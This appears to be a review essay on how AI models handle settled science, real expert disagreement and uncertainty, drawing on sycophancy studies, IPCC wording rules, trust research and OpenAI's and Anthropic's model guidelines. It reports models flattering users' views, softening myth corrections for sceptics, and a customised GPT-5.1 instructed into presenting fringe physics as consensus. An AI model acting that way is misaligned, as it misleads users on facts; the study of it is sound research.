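*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B on climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. Some questions concerned established facts, such as whether human activity is the main cause of warming since 1950. Others presented a common myth as the user's own claim, which the model should correct. The user could be neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical. The concerned user helped show whether models reacted to doubt or to any sign of strong feeling.

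The paper reports 135,000 single-turn responses, though its breakdown of three models, three subjects and 22,500 conditions would give 202,500. A judge scored responses from 0 to 3 for false balance and for faithfulness to the consensus, and found almost no false balance at any level of scepticism. To detect smaller changes, Cheon also measured how often the models used phrases that assert a consensus, hedge or present two sides.

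Llama's answers asserted the consensus on climate change more strongly when the user was sceptical. The rate of consensus-asserting phrases rose from 0.066 with a neutral user to 0.185 with a strongly sceptical one, while the rates of hedging and two-sided phrases hardly changed. For Qwen, the rate of consensus-asserting phrases rose by 0.054, though the tone softened, and for Mistral it rose by only 0.002. Concerned users had almost no effect on any of the models. A separate judge compared pairs of Llama's answers and rated the answer to the sceptical user as more assertive in 63.6% of the pairs.

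Llama was less consistent on vaccines. The table shows how its rate of consensus-asserting phrases changed when a strongly sceptical user replaced a neutral one:

| Subject | Questions about facts | Corrections of myths |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | +0.112 | +0.133 |
| Vaccines | +0.049 | −0.050 |

Llama therefore corrected vaccine myths less firmly when the user seemed to believe them, which is when a firm correction matters most. Qwen, by contrast, stated vaccine facts more firmly to sceptical users, and the increase was about as large as for its statements about climate.

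Some models' answers weakened more in longer conversations. Cheon had users express growing doubt about climate change over five turns, ending with conspiracy theories. Llama's average assertiveness score fell only from 2.63 to 2.54, because its statements of fact weakened by 0.38 while its corrections of myths strengthened by 0.50. Qwen weakened by 0.22 overall, and Mistral became more assertive by 0.17. The finding that models do not weaken their support for the consensus therefore applies better to single replies than to long arguments, although the five-turn test used few questions.

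Cheon also trained probes to tell from a model's activations whether the user was neutral or strongly sceptical. The best probes were right every time for Llama and Qwen but only 72% of the time for Mistral. Cheon concludes that Mistral's answers stayed the same because its activations barely reflected the user's doubt, and that they might change in other settings. The change in Mistral's answers over five turns fits this explanation. But the sceptical and neutral prompts used different words, so a successful probe may be detecting the wording, which wouldn't show that the model represents the user's attitude.

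Counting phrases is a crude way to measure false balance. An answer could give equal space to scientists and deniers without using the phrases on the list, or state a fact firmly without mentioning a consensus. The drop of 0.050 on vaccine myths means Llama used fewer assertive phrases, not that it endorsed the myths or called the evidence mixed. The judge's low scores for false balance are more direct evidence, but a four-point scale could miss small changes. All three models are small and old, so larger ones might behave differently.

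### Tests of larger models

The best evidence on widely used systems comes from *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026). The experiment ran 7,500 conversations with systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek. A scripted user revealed a randomly assigned political identity through small talk, asked a question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. The topics were abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and whether pineapple belongs on pizza.

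All six systems adapted to the user's views on pizza, so they could tell people what they wanted to hear. But on climate change and Nazism, five of the six held firm for every user. The exception, xAI's Grok, accommodated climate sceptics the most. Timoneda counted an answer that took no position as a refusal, so a system could not pass by describing both sides. On abortion, by contrast, Google's Gemma refused to take a position with any user. Most of the systems therefore treated a contested value question differently from an established fact, as they should.

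Adas and colleagues separated the effect of a user's opinion from the effect of an instruction. They gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, 160 prompts ten times each. In some prompts, the user stated a belief and then asked a yes-or-no question. The prompts included opposite beliefs equally often, so if the stated belief had no effect, the answers should agree with it 50% of the time. On the cause of climate change, the answers agreed with the user's belief 54% of the time.

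Instructions had a much larger effect. In other prompts, the user asked the model to focus on evidence for or against the stated belief before answering. A model that ignored this request would still give the answer it favoured 50% of the time, and one that always complied would do so 100% of the time. The models averaged 63% on climate change and 75% on whether the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees. If they always complied when the request favoured the true answer, then when it favoured the false answer they complied about a quarter of the time on climate and half the time on triangles. Some of the triangle answers were defensible, because the models pointed out that the rule fails on curved surfaces.

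Few of the answers were balanced. For every topic and model, at most 11% avoided a yes or no, and the share was highest for abortion and LGBT rights. But the prompts required a yes or no, which discourages balanced answers. A model might still create false balance when a user asks an open question such as "What should I know about vaccines and autism?"

Results for older systems are mixed. *Confident but Conflicted* (2026) tested how models respond to false claims about genetically modified food, 5G, vaccines and the flavouring MSG. GPT-4o's answers mostly stayed the same, shifting slightly only when a claim came with both an authoritative source and strong apparent evidence. For *Just Asking Questions* (2025), FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues asked chatbots about nine conspiracy theories in November 2024, as a casually curious user might. Safeguards varied greatly by chatbot and by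 theory. They seemed strongest where a theory was racist or concerned a national trauma such as the September 11 attacks, which suggests that companies had designed them around particular topics more than around weak evidence in general.

Together, these tests provide little evidence that current models routinely create false balance when a user doubts settled science. They show more clearly that how firmly a model answers can depend on the topic, the instructions and the length of the conversation.

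### Presenting a live dispute as settled

A model can also make the opposite mistake and present an open question as settled, or a fringe view as the consensus. Collins and colleagues showed how easily someone can make a model do this. They gave two customised versions of GPT-5.1 ten papers each from viXra, an online archive of physics outside the mainstream, and told them to treat the papers as authoritative and not to compare them with mainstream science. Choosing the papers took about ten hours per subject, and the researchers did not retrain the model.

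Two physicists marked the answers out of ten. Ordinary GPT-5.1 scored between 6 and 10 on every question. The customised version never scored above 2 on gravitational waves, and mostly scored 0 on the fine-structure constant, a number that measures the strength of the electromagnetic force. When the researchers asked whether a deeper law could explain this constant, the customised model said yes and presented this as the consistent view "across the literature", whereas the physicists' answer was that nobody knows yet.

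The experiment shows that a model can write a fluent account of a consensus from ten selected papers. It doesn't show that ordinary models give fringe science too much weight, because the researchers had told this one to rely on fringe papers. Collins and colleagues add that a change in what people write online could shift models' answers without any deliberate interference. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

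Real experts can also make an open question sound settled. The economists in Koehler's study split 38% to 36% on the minimum wage, but one commented that the evidence "pretty decisively" showed no effect on employment. A model that repeated this comment without the panel's results would hide an almost even split.

People who object to false balance can make this mistake too. Boykoff and Boykoff also found that 78% of 367 newspaper articles gave balanced attention to different courses of action on global warming, and they treated this as bias because scientists had called for immediate and mandatory measures. A writer at the blog Inkstain (2008) objected that this confuses what the science says with what people ought to do. Climate scientists can say how much warming a policy would prevent, but its costs and who should bear them are also questions of economics and value. Jones, who thought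 the evidence for warming was overwhelming, likewise considered the argument about policy far from resolved.

### When to call a question settled

Some parts of a topic can be settled while others are not. In 2011, Jones considered it settled that the planet was warming, but thought it still uncertain how fast and how far temperatures would rise. Jones also found no convincing evidence that genetically modified crops endanger health, but noted that economists disagree about whether the crops help or harm poor farmers. "Is climate change settled?" and "Are modified crops good?" are therefore too broad to have a single answer.

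A strong case for calling a claim settled rests on several independent lines of evidence. For climate change, Jones cites measurements of rising carbon dioxide in Hawaii since 1959, ice cores that record its level over half a million years, the basic physics of how the gas traps heat, and three independent records of global temperature. Independent lines of evidence are unlikely to mislead in the same way. If three independent lines each have a 10% chance of being misleading, the chance that all three are is 0.1%. But if all three rely on an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and would all mislead if it were false, the chance that all three mislead is at least 5%.

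Agreement among qualified people is useful evidence too, especially if it increases with expertise. In a 2008 survey that Jones cites, 82% of Earth scientists thought human activity had significantly affected temperatures, compared with 97% of specialists in atmospheric physics. If the specialists had agreed less than the others, that would be a reason for caution, because they know the evidence best. Agreement also counts for more if the experts reached it independently.

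Even a broad consensus can be wrong. In the early 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. The Australian researchers Barry Marshall and Robin Warren proposed that bacteria caused most ulcers. Jones notes that news organisations failed to report this apparently eccentric idea, which later won the researchers a Nobel Prize. A model that treated the doctors' agreement as conclusive would have confidently given the wrong cause for most ulcers.

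The evidence for the old view was weaker than the agreement suggested. Drugs that reduced acid healed ulcers, but they would also have done so if bacteria had damaged the stomach lining and acid kept the wound open. The ulcers often returned when patients stopped taking the drugs, which the bacterial theory could explain. Evidence can settle a question only if it distinguishes the accepted answer from its serious rivals. Later trials did this by showing that antibiotics could prevent ulcers from coming back.

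Some dissenters deserve more attention than others. Marshall and Warren had found bacteria in patients' stomachs, and other doctors could check for them. Jones contrasts them with someone who blames ulcers on demonic possession. When a minority offers evidence that others can test, a model can take it seriously and still give the majority's answer a much higher probability until the evidence has been tested.

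A claim can be settled without being certain if the evidence makes it so probable that further argument is unlikely to change the answer. A model should state such a claim plainly and reconsider it when new evidence appears, but not merely because a user repeats an old objection.

Tests that contain only settled questions can't detect overconfidence on open ones, because a model that answered everything with complete confidence would pass. Koehler's experiments suggest a better measure, how well people distinguish issues on which experts agree from issues on which they don't. Researchers could test models the same way by mixing questions about vaccines and evolution with ones about the minimum wage and the fine-structure constant, and adding the same sceptical user to each. A good model would stay firm only on the settled questions.

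## Wording that keeps the two apart, and how readers take it

Even a writer who knows a question is open can mislead readers by not saying whether experts disagree, the evidence is thin or the writer just doesn't know. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has rules for this so that the many scientists who write its reports describe what they know in consistent terms. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) set them out in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*.

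### The climate panel's two scales

The IPCC expresses *confidence* in words. It rates the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement about it as low, medium or high, then combines the two ratings into one of five levels, from very low to very high confidence. There is no formula for combining them, so authors have to explain their reasoning in the chapter. Confidence is not a probability, so "medium confidence" doesn't mean 50%.

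*Likelihood* is a probability, and each term has a fixed range:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The panel's 2021 report on the physical science of climate change applied both scales to its estimate of how much the planet would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. Its best estimate was 3°C, with a "likely" range of 2.5 to 4°C and high confidence. "Likely" means there is at least a 66% chance that the true value is in that range. "High confidence" describes the basis for that statement, which included measured warming, ancient climates and the physics of processes such as cloud formation. Neither term gives the share of climate scientists who accept the range.

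The report also gave a "very likely" range of 2 to 5°C, with high confidence in the lower end but only medium confidence in the upper end. A probability alone could not have shown that the lower end was better supported.

Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors not to use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. If half of the available climate models predict more rain in a region and half predict less, authors shouldn't conclude that the chance of more rain is about 50% unless they have good reason to treat the models as equally reliable and independent. Otherwise, they should report limited evidence and low agreement, and explain what would make rainfall rise or fall. When the evidence is overwhelming, authors may state a finding as a fact, without a qualifier. For example, the 2021 report called human influence on warming unequivocal.

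The confidence scale's main weakness is that it combines evidence and agreement. "Medium confidence" could describe a question with plenty of evidence that scientists interpret differently, or one with only a few studies that all agree. A reader would want to hear the competing arguments in the first case and to wait for more research in the second. The guidance also doesn't specify whether "agreement" means agreement among scientists, studies or models. A language model that borrowed the system would therefore do better to report evidence and agreement separately.

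The IPCC's own authors have had trouble with these terms. Janzwood's *Confident, likely, or both?* examines three special reports that the IPCC published after its fifth assessment. The panel had not updated its framework for using them since 2010, despite criticism that authors had applied it inconsistently and that the differences between its scales were unclear.

### How readers interpret the likelihood terms

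Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, asked people in 24 countries what probabilities they thought sentences from the IPCC conveyed. Their answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended: they took "very likely" to mean something less likely than it should, and "very unlikely" to mean something more likely. Printing the numerical range beside each term brought readers closer to the intended meaning.

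The definitions may be part of the problem. An outcome with a 99% probability counts as "likely" on the panel's scale, but in conversation, calling an outcome "likely" usually implies that it is not almost certain. Readers who have not seen the table have no reason to read the word differently.

Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that readers may interpret a term differently depending on how serious the outcome is. "Unlikely" might convey one probability for a catastrophic flood and another for a light shower. Framing affects numbers too. A 10% chance of dying sounds worse than a 90% chance of surviving, so the guidance suggests reporting both figures.

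### Conflicting sources and vague sources

People also react differently to disagreement between sources than to vagueness from each source, even when the overall range of estimates is the same. In three studies, Smithson (1999, *Conflict Aversion*) found that people generally preferred two vague sources that agreed to two equally believable sources that contradicted each other, and considered the conflicting sources less credible. But when the outcome was bad, people were almost evenly divided between conflict and vagueness, and when a bad outcome was very probable, they tended to prefer conflict. One possible reason is that conflicting sources let people hope the more optimistic one is right.

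Zhu, Shou and colleagues (2025), in *Conflictive Uncertainty*, found the same aversion in newer experiments. They asked 100 British and American adults to imagine four decisions, such as whether to buy a new medicine. Two bloggers estimated the chance of success. For half the participants, both bloggers gave a range of 30% to 70%, and for the other half, one said 30% and the other 70%.

The researchers measured how attractive each option was by finding the known chance of success that a participant would accept in its place. A lower chance means the option was less attractive.

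| Average response | Both bloggers say 30–70% | One says 30%, the other 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility of the bloggers, from 0 to 100 | 41 | 24 |
| Known chance of success judged equally attractive | 45% | 38% |

Trusting the conflicting bloggers less may be rational. If their exact figures describe the same chance, at least one must be wrong, whereas two people who say "30% to 70%" can both be right.

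A second experiment, with 195 people, varied the sources' occupations. Conflict reduced doctors' credibility ratings from 62 to 51 and politicians' from 41 to 26. But 36% of participants rated the conflicting sources at least as credible as the vague ones.

In the third experiment, 120 of the 240 participants rated the conflicting sources before learning that they were doctors. Average credibility then rose from 39 to 55, about the same as the 54 for vague sources whose occupation participants didn't know. The other group had known from the start that the sources were doctors, and asking them to reconsider produced no such rise. Telling readers who disagrees can therefore restore much of the credibility lost through disagreement, at least when readers respect those people.

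Conflict aversion may also depend on what people compare. In *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information*, Dan, Sanghvi and Levy (2025) had participants choose between a small certain payment and a larger uncertain one. Whether the uncertainty came from conflict or vagueness made no detectable difference to their choices. But when participants chose directly between a conflicting lottery and an equivalent vague one, they overwhelmingly avoided the conflicting one. Direct comparison doesn't fully explain the results of Zhu and colleagues, who still found a difference in their first experiment, where each participant saw only one kind of uncertainty. The tasks also differed in other ways, including whether credibility was part of the question.

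Confident sources can also have too much influence. Baillon et al. (2012) found that when sources conflicted, people gave extra weight to those that expressed certainty. If a model quotes a confident expert and a cautious one, readers may therefore favour the confident expert, even if the cautious one has better evidence.

A writer could avoid much of this reaction by turning every disagreement into a range, but that would hide whether the experts are unsure or each sure of a different figure. "Estimates run from 30% to 70%" sounds calmer than "one expert says 30% and another says 70%", but it leaves readers unable to tell what would help resolve the disagreement. Experts who are all unsure may just need more data, whereas if each is sure, someone should find out why they disagree, because one of them may have made a mistake.

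### Does admitting uncertainty reduce trust?

Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, collected 48 publications that described 68 experiments with 38,947 people. Each experiment compared a message about science that mentioned uncertainty with one that didn't. The researchers distinguished four kinds of uncertainty and counted an effect as negative if people believed the message less, found it less credible or were less willing to follow its advice:

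| Kind of uncertainty | Typical message | Publications with negative effects | Publications with positive effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Scientists disagree, or studies conflict | 17 | 0 |
| Technical | A numerical range or probability | 0 | 7 |
| Deficient | Much remains unknown | 7 | 6 |
| Scientific | Future research could change the conclusion | 1 | 2 |

These counts are the review's, and some of the studies it lists don't fit the pattern. In an experiment on electromagnetic fields, a message about disagreement improved people's opinion of the state of scientific knowledge. In work on chemical hazards, stating uncertainty as numbers led people to trust the source more but see it as less expert.

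A "negative" effect also isn't always harmful. In 7 of the 17 publications on disagreement, the only negative effect was that people felt less certain or thought that scientists were less certain. This is appropriate if scientists really do disagree, but harmful if the disagreement is false or exaggerated, as in experiments that presented vaccine safety as a two-sided dispute.

The effect of a message can depend on the reader's existing views. In one experiment described in the review, reading about scientific disagreement over vaccine safety made supporters of vaccines more supportive and opponents more opposed. In another, people were told that 60%, 80% or 98% of experts agreed about an environmental policy. Higher agreement increased support among people who trusted scientists but reduced it among people who did not, possibly because near-unanimity looked to them like collusion. Stating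 the exact share of experts who agree can therefore inform readers without persuading them.

Experiments that compare several kinds of uncertainty are more informative than a count of separate studies, because they use the same topics and measures for each kind. In Gustafson and Rice (2019), *The effects of uncertainty frames in three science communication topics*, 2,247 Americans read about climate change, dangerous machinery or labels on genetically modified food. Mentioning disagreement had some negative effects for climate change but not for the other topics. The other three kinds of uncertainty had no significant effects on any topic.

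Later reviews also suggest that the effects are small. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) combined results from 43 articles. Mentioning disagreement increased people's sense of uncertainty by 0.41 standard deviations, compared with 0.13 for technical uncertainty. Disagreement made attitudes less favourable by only 0.12 and had no clear effect on credibility. Technical uncertainty made attitudes less favourable by 0.15. This conflicts with the more encouraging pattern in Gustafson and Rice's review, but the figure comes from just three comparisons.

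In *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026) found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source across 28 studies, 23 of which had null results. Most of the studies used fictitious communicators, so the results may not apply well to sources that readers already know. Still, fear of losing trust seems a weak reason to hide uncertainty.

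Vague statements of uncertainty may reduce trust more than precise ones. Scimex's *Numbers speak louder than words when communicating uncertainty in statistics* describes a study of more than 10,000 people in 12 countries who read COVID statistics. Adding a numerical range slightly reduced trust in the figures but not in their source. Saying only that the true number could be higher or lower reduced trust in both.

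Hiding uncertainty can also reduce trust later. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes an experiment by Batteux and colleagues, who gave people either a confident or an uncertain message about how well COVID vaccines worked. When participants then learned that the vaccines worked less well than first stated, trust in the government representative generally fell, but less among those who had received the uncertain message.

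### Hedges from a chatbot

Most of this research concerns people who report on science, but Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested hedges from an AI system in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*. They had 404 people answer medical questions, with or without answers from a fictional AI search engine. Some of the engine's answers contained first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but", and others impersonal ones such as "It's not clear, but".

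First-person hedges made participants less confident in the system and less likely to agree with it, and their own answers became more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggested that they copied fewer of the system's wrong answers, though they still copied some. Impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

This fits the distinction between the two claims. "I'm not sure" is about the system, so it gives people a reason to check the system's answer. "It's not clear" could mean that the system lacks information or that nobody knows, and if nobody knows, checking would be pointless. But the experiment did not establish this explanation, and a significant result for one kind of hedge but not the other doesn't prove that the two differ. The finding is best treated as an early result about one task and an invented system.

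*Dual Effects of Uncertainty Expression in Human-Computer Interaction* (2025), a study published in Chinese, examined the question in an online experiment on a controversial scientific issue. The results suggested that people judge an AI system's output more by features of the content than by the role the system is given. If so, labelling a chatbot an "expert" or an "assistant" may matter less than how it expresses uncertainty.

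A hedge improves people's decisions only if it appears mainly on wrong answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. It hedges on 20 answers, and the user takes those questions to another source, which is right 70% of the time. If the hedges fall at random, 16 of the hedged answers were right and 4 were wrong. The user ends up with 64 right answers from the model and 14 from the other source, a total of 78, which is fewer than the 80 they would get by trusting the model every time. If 15 of the 20 hedges instead fall on wrong answers, the user gets 75 right answers from the model and 14 from the other source, a total of 89.

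The wording is the same in both cases, so developers can't make hedges useful by choosing better phrases alone.

### Saying who is unsure, and about what

Many common phrases mention uncertainty without saying whose it is. "It is unclear", "there is some uncertainty" and "this is debated" are convenient because they are hard to prove wrong, but they tell the reader very little. The examples below use questions from earlier sections:

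| Vague wording | What it leaves open | Clearer wording |
|---|---|---|
| "It is unclear when Adam Kalai was born." | Whether records conflict or the model lacks the date | "I don't know when Adam Kalai was born." |
| "Evolution is controversial." | Who rejects it, and which part | "Nearly all scientists accept that humans evolved, but a sizeable minority of American adults do not." |
| "There is uncertainty about the mole." | Whether the doctors disagree or the photograph shows too little | "Six of ten dermatologists called it malignant from the photograph. A biopsy could show whether they are right." |
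| "The minimum wage is debated." | Who disagrees, about which effect, and how evenly | "Leading economists on one panel split 38% to 36% on whether raising it makes jobs noticeably harder to find for low-skilled workers." |

"Experts are unsure" and "experts disagree" are also different claims. On the minimum wage question, "economists are unsure" describes only the 27% of the panel who said they were uncertain. Most of the other economists were split between the two sides.

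Numbers help when it is clear what they measure. "Six of the ten dermatologists" and "a 30% chance that the biopsy finds cancer" are both clearer than a bare percentage. A number describing a disagreement should come with the group and the exact claim, since a precise share of an unnamed group can mislead more than a vague phrase. Koehler's experiments on false balance showed that even exact shares may not outweigh a vivid quotation from each side.

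A number should also be no more precise than the evidence allows. Mastrandrea and colleagues advise authors who know only whether a quantity will rise or fall to state the direction and their confidence in it. If authors can support a range, they should give it, with a probability when possible. They should give a full set of probabilities only when they have the data or a formal survey of experts to support one.

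A language model's equivalent of that support is a record of how often its answers are right when it gives a particular number. Many of the models that Müller and colleagues tested gave high confidence scores that had little or no relationship to accuracy. For such a model, "I'm not sure, so check this against a medical reference" would be more honest than a percentage, provided it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones.

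## What an honest answer contains when experts split

Clear wording lets a model report that experts disagree without seeming unsure itself, or express its own uncertainty without implying that experts disagree. Developers still have to decide which of the two a model should express and what else its answer should include. OpenAI and Anthropic have published documents that cover this, though both acknowledge that their models don't always behave as the documents describe.

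### OpenAI's rules on disagreement

The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a public description of how its models should behave, states that when a topic has several perspectives, a model should give the strongest arguments for each and "allocate attention proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support".

Acceptance and evidence can conflict. Suppose a model writes 300 words on whether humans evolved and divides them by acceptance among American adults. The 17% who reject evolution get about 50 words. If the model uses acceptance among scientists instead, the doubters get at most 6, and the biological evidence alone would hardly justify that many. The rule doesn't specify whose acceptance counts or what to do when acceptance and evidence conflict.

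Other parts of the document say that on factual questions, such as evolution, models should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, they should generally describe the relevant laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance, though they should state clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong.

The hardest case is a factual question on which experts disagree because the evidence is incomplete. Experts accept a theory largely because of the evidence for it, so a model that treats their acceptance and the evidence as independent reasons to believe the theory will count some of the evidence twice.

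The amount of space a view gets is also a poor guide to its probability. An unfamiliar theory may take three paragraphs to explain even if the model assigns it a 5% probability, while the familiar theory it rates most likely may take only a sentence. Readers may still treat space as a signal, as Koehler's participants did when they read one comment from each side. A model should therefore state how many experts accept each view and what probability it assigns to each.

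OpenAI also warns against "false neutrality" where no valid opposing view exists. Its example is whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, which a model should answer with a plain yes. That example is too easy to be very instructive, because nobody disputes the answer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, makes the same complaint about many examples in the latest edition.

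### OpenAI's rules on uncertainty

A separate part of the 2025 edition covers the model's own uncertainty. Its rule of thumb is that a model should express uncertainty whenever doing so would or should affect what the user does. OpenAI lists the possible causes: gaps in knowledge or reasoning, outdated information, unclear requests, things nobody can know, and an unpredictable future. Disagreement among experts isn't on the list. This separates reporting disagreement from expressing the model's own uncertainty, but gives models no guidance on combining the two.

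OpenAI's example of how a model should answer "Are you conscious?" includes both human disagreement and the model's own uncertainty. The model mentions that people have long debated consciousness, explains that there is no agreed definition or reliable test, and adds that it is "quite uncertain" itself.

The document also ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking doesn't determine when a model should hedge. Suppose the outcomes are worth 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, and an answer has a probability *p* of being right. The average scores are:

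- 4*p* for a confident answer
- 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, for a hedged answer
- 2 for no answer

A confident answer scores best when *p* is above 50% and silence scores best when it is below, so hedging never beats both. But if a confident wrong answer loses 4 points, the average score for a confident answer falls to 8*p* − 4, and hedging is best between 50% and 83%. If it loses 10 points, hedging is best up to about 92%. The model therefore has to estimate roughly how much harm a confident mistake would do, and OpenAI asks for more explicit uncertainty when the stakes are high.

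By default, models should express uncertainty in phrases such as "I think" or "I'm not sure" and avoid percentages unless someone asks for them. This default is sensible for a model whose percentages have no track record. But if a model's percentages match its accuracy, readers lose useful information without them, since people interpret phrases like "I think" in different ways.

A more doubtful rule is that a model asked for its opinion should present the answer as subjective instead of expressing uncertainty. This works for matters of taste, such as whether anchovy ice cream is good. But someone who asks for a model's opinion on how the minimum wage affects jobs may want an estimate of a fact, and calling that estimate subjective hides that it could be wrong.

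OpenAI has since revised the document. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new structure based on five values, including honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises this value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. The revision also changed some default behaviours and dropped most of the detailed style guidance, so some of the 2025 wording may no longer apply. Mowshowitz compared the two editions and judged them similar in philosophy and practice.

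### Anthropic's rules

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which relies more on judgement than on fixed rules. It asks Claude to keep its uncertainty calibrated to evidence and reasoning, even when this conflicts with the position of an official scientific or government body. Claude may disagree with experts if it has good reason, and it should not give deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy. Where there is no empirical or moral consensus, it should offer balanced perspectives.

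Calibration is a better standard than attention because it concerns how likely a claim is to be true. Under this standard, Claude's confidence in a claim should change little if a health ministry reverses its advice without new evidence, but may need to change a great deal if the ministry publishes a large new trial.

A model would have good reason to disagree with experts if it had decisive evidence that they lacked, but an impression that it had understood the arguments better would not be enough.

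The rule about balance also requires Claude to judge whether a consensus exists, and among whom. Models often estimate poorly how opinion is divided, so Claude could follow the rule and still present balanced views on the wrong questions.

Askell and Carlsmith use an example about referrals to explain why they prefer judgement to rules. If Anthropic trained Claude to always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics, even when this didn't serve the person, Claude might learn that it cares more about covering itself than about helping. A model trained to add "experts disagree" to every difficult answer might learn something similar.

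The two companies' documents also raise the question of whether a model should claim to have no view. When a user asks "Do you believe in affirmative action?", one of the replies OpenAI approved in 2025 begins "I don't have any opinions on that". Philosophers dispute whether models have beliefs at all, but if a model's answers consistently favour one side, this reply will mislead the user about what to expect from it. "I'd rather not take a side" is safer, because it is true whether or not the model has a view.

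### Five parts of an answer

When experts disagree, a complete answer covers what they agree on, who disagrees and in what proportion, why they disagree, how likely the model thinks each answer is and why, and what would settle the dispute.

Suppose specialists disagree about whether a certain drug prevents migraines, and a patient asks a model whether to take it. If the specialists all agree the drug is safe for short periods, the patient should know this. Otherwise, the patient may assume the drug's safety is in dispute too.

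The proportions, whether 55–45 or 95–5 among headache specialists, help the patient judge how unusual each position is. It also matters who is split, since disagreement among general practitioners may reflect older training. The answer should also specify the exact claim in dispute, because specialists who divide evenly over whether the drug works for most patients might all agree that it works for some.

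The patient also needs to know what the disagreement is about. If the specialists interpret the same trials differently, the patient may want a second opinion about the evidence. If they agree that the drug prevents one migraine a month but disagree about whether that is worth daily nausea, the patient is better placed than any specialist to decide.

An even split among specialists doesn't tell the patient how likely the drug is to work. Suppose the drug is worth 10 points to the patient if it works, and its side effects take away 4 points if it doesn't. With a probability *p* of working, its average value is 10*p* − 4(1 − *p*), or 14*p* − 4, which is positive when *p* is above about 29%. The patient should refuse the drug at 20% and take it at 60%, and specialists could be evenly split in either case.

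The model should explain what its credence is based on, so that users don't count the same evidence twice. Suppose a patient moves from 50% to 70% after reading a survey of specialists. If the model also gives 70% and the patient treats this as independent evidence, the patient will end up at about 84%. But if the model based its figure on the same survey, the patient should stay at 70%.

Knowing what would settle the question lets the patient decide whether to wait. Suppose the drug gains the patient 10 points if it works and loses 4 if it doesn't. At a 60% chance of working, taking it is worth 4.4 points on average. If a test could show in advance whether it would work, the patient would take it only when it would, for an average of 0.6 × 10 = 6 points. The test is therefore worth up to 1.6 points in cost and delay. A model that doesn't mention the test leaves the patient to choose between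 taking the drug and refusing it, without the option of testing first.

### A settled fact that the public disputes

Many answers need only some of these parts. If a parent asks whether the vaccine for measles, mumps and rubella causes autism, a poor answer would be:

> "There are strong feelings on both sides. Some parents and researchers believe there is a link, while health authorities say there is not."

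A better one would be:

> "No. Large studies have found that vaccinated children are no more likely to develop autism than unvaccinated children. Some parents still worry about a link, partly because of a 1998 paper that the journal later retracted."

The poor answer presents a public dispute as a scientific one. Each of its statements may be true, since a few researchers do believe in a link, but the parent will reasonably conclude that the evidence is mixed. A developer can catch this mistake by checking whether the model can name qualified people on each side and the evidence they rely on. If one side has only worried parents and a retracted paper, the answer should make that clear.

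### A real split among experts

The minimum wage is a harder case. Suppose a user asks whether raising it costs jobs. A poor answer would be:

> "Economists are divided, so there is about a 50% chance that it does."

A better one would be:

> "Most economists accept that a very high minimum wage would cost jobs, but they disagree about increases of the size governments usually consider. In a 2016 study, 38% of a panel of leading economists thought that raising the US federal minimum made it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, 36% disagreed and 27% were uncertain. The effect on jobs depends largely on the size of the increase and on employers' power to hold wages down. I think a small increase probably has little effect. I'm less sure about a large one in a low-wage area, because researchers have studied fewer of those. Comparing places that made large increases with similar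 places that didn't would help settle it."

The view in the last part is an example of how a model can state its own. A model that assessed the research differently should give a different view.

The poor answer presents a poll result as a probability. Of the 74 economists left after excluding those who were uncertain, 38 (51%) agreed with the statement. As the earlier example of ten experts showed, the same split can support very different probabilities, depending on how accurate and independent the experts are. The poor answer also changes the claim, because an economist could think that a higher minimum wage eliminates some jobs without making jobs noticeably harder to find.

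Models can also make the opposite mistake and present their own view as the view of experts. "Most economists think small increases are harmless" sounds like a survey result. If the model has only read some studies and found them convincing, it should say "I think" instead of "most economists think."

The panel's figures are also at least a decade old, and economists may have changed their minds. A model that can search the web should look for a newer survey, and any model should give the date of whichever survey it cites. OpenAI takes the same approach to a simpler question in its 2025 rules, which count it as a mistake for a model to give the 2022 census figure for Paraguay's population, because newer estimates exist.

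### An obscure fact that the model doesn't know

If a user asks for Adam Kalai's date of birth and the model has no reliable record of it, "Sources differ on this" would be a poor answer. "I don't know, but Kalai's website or a published biography might give it" would be better.

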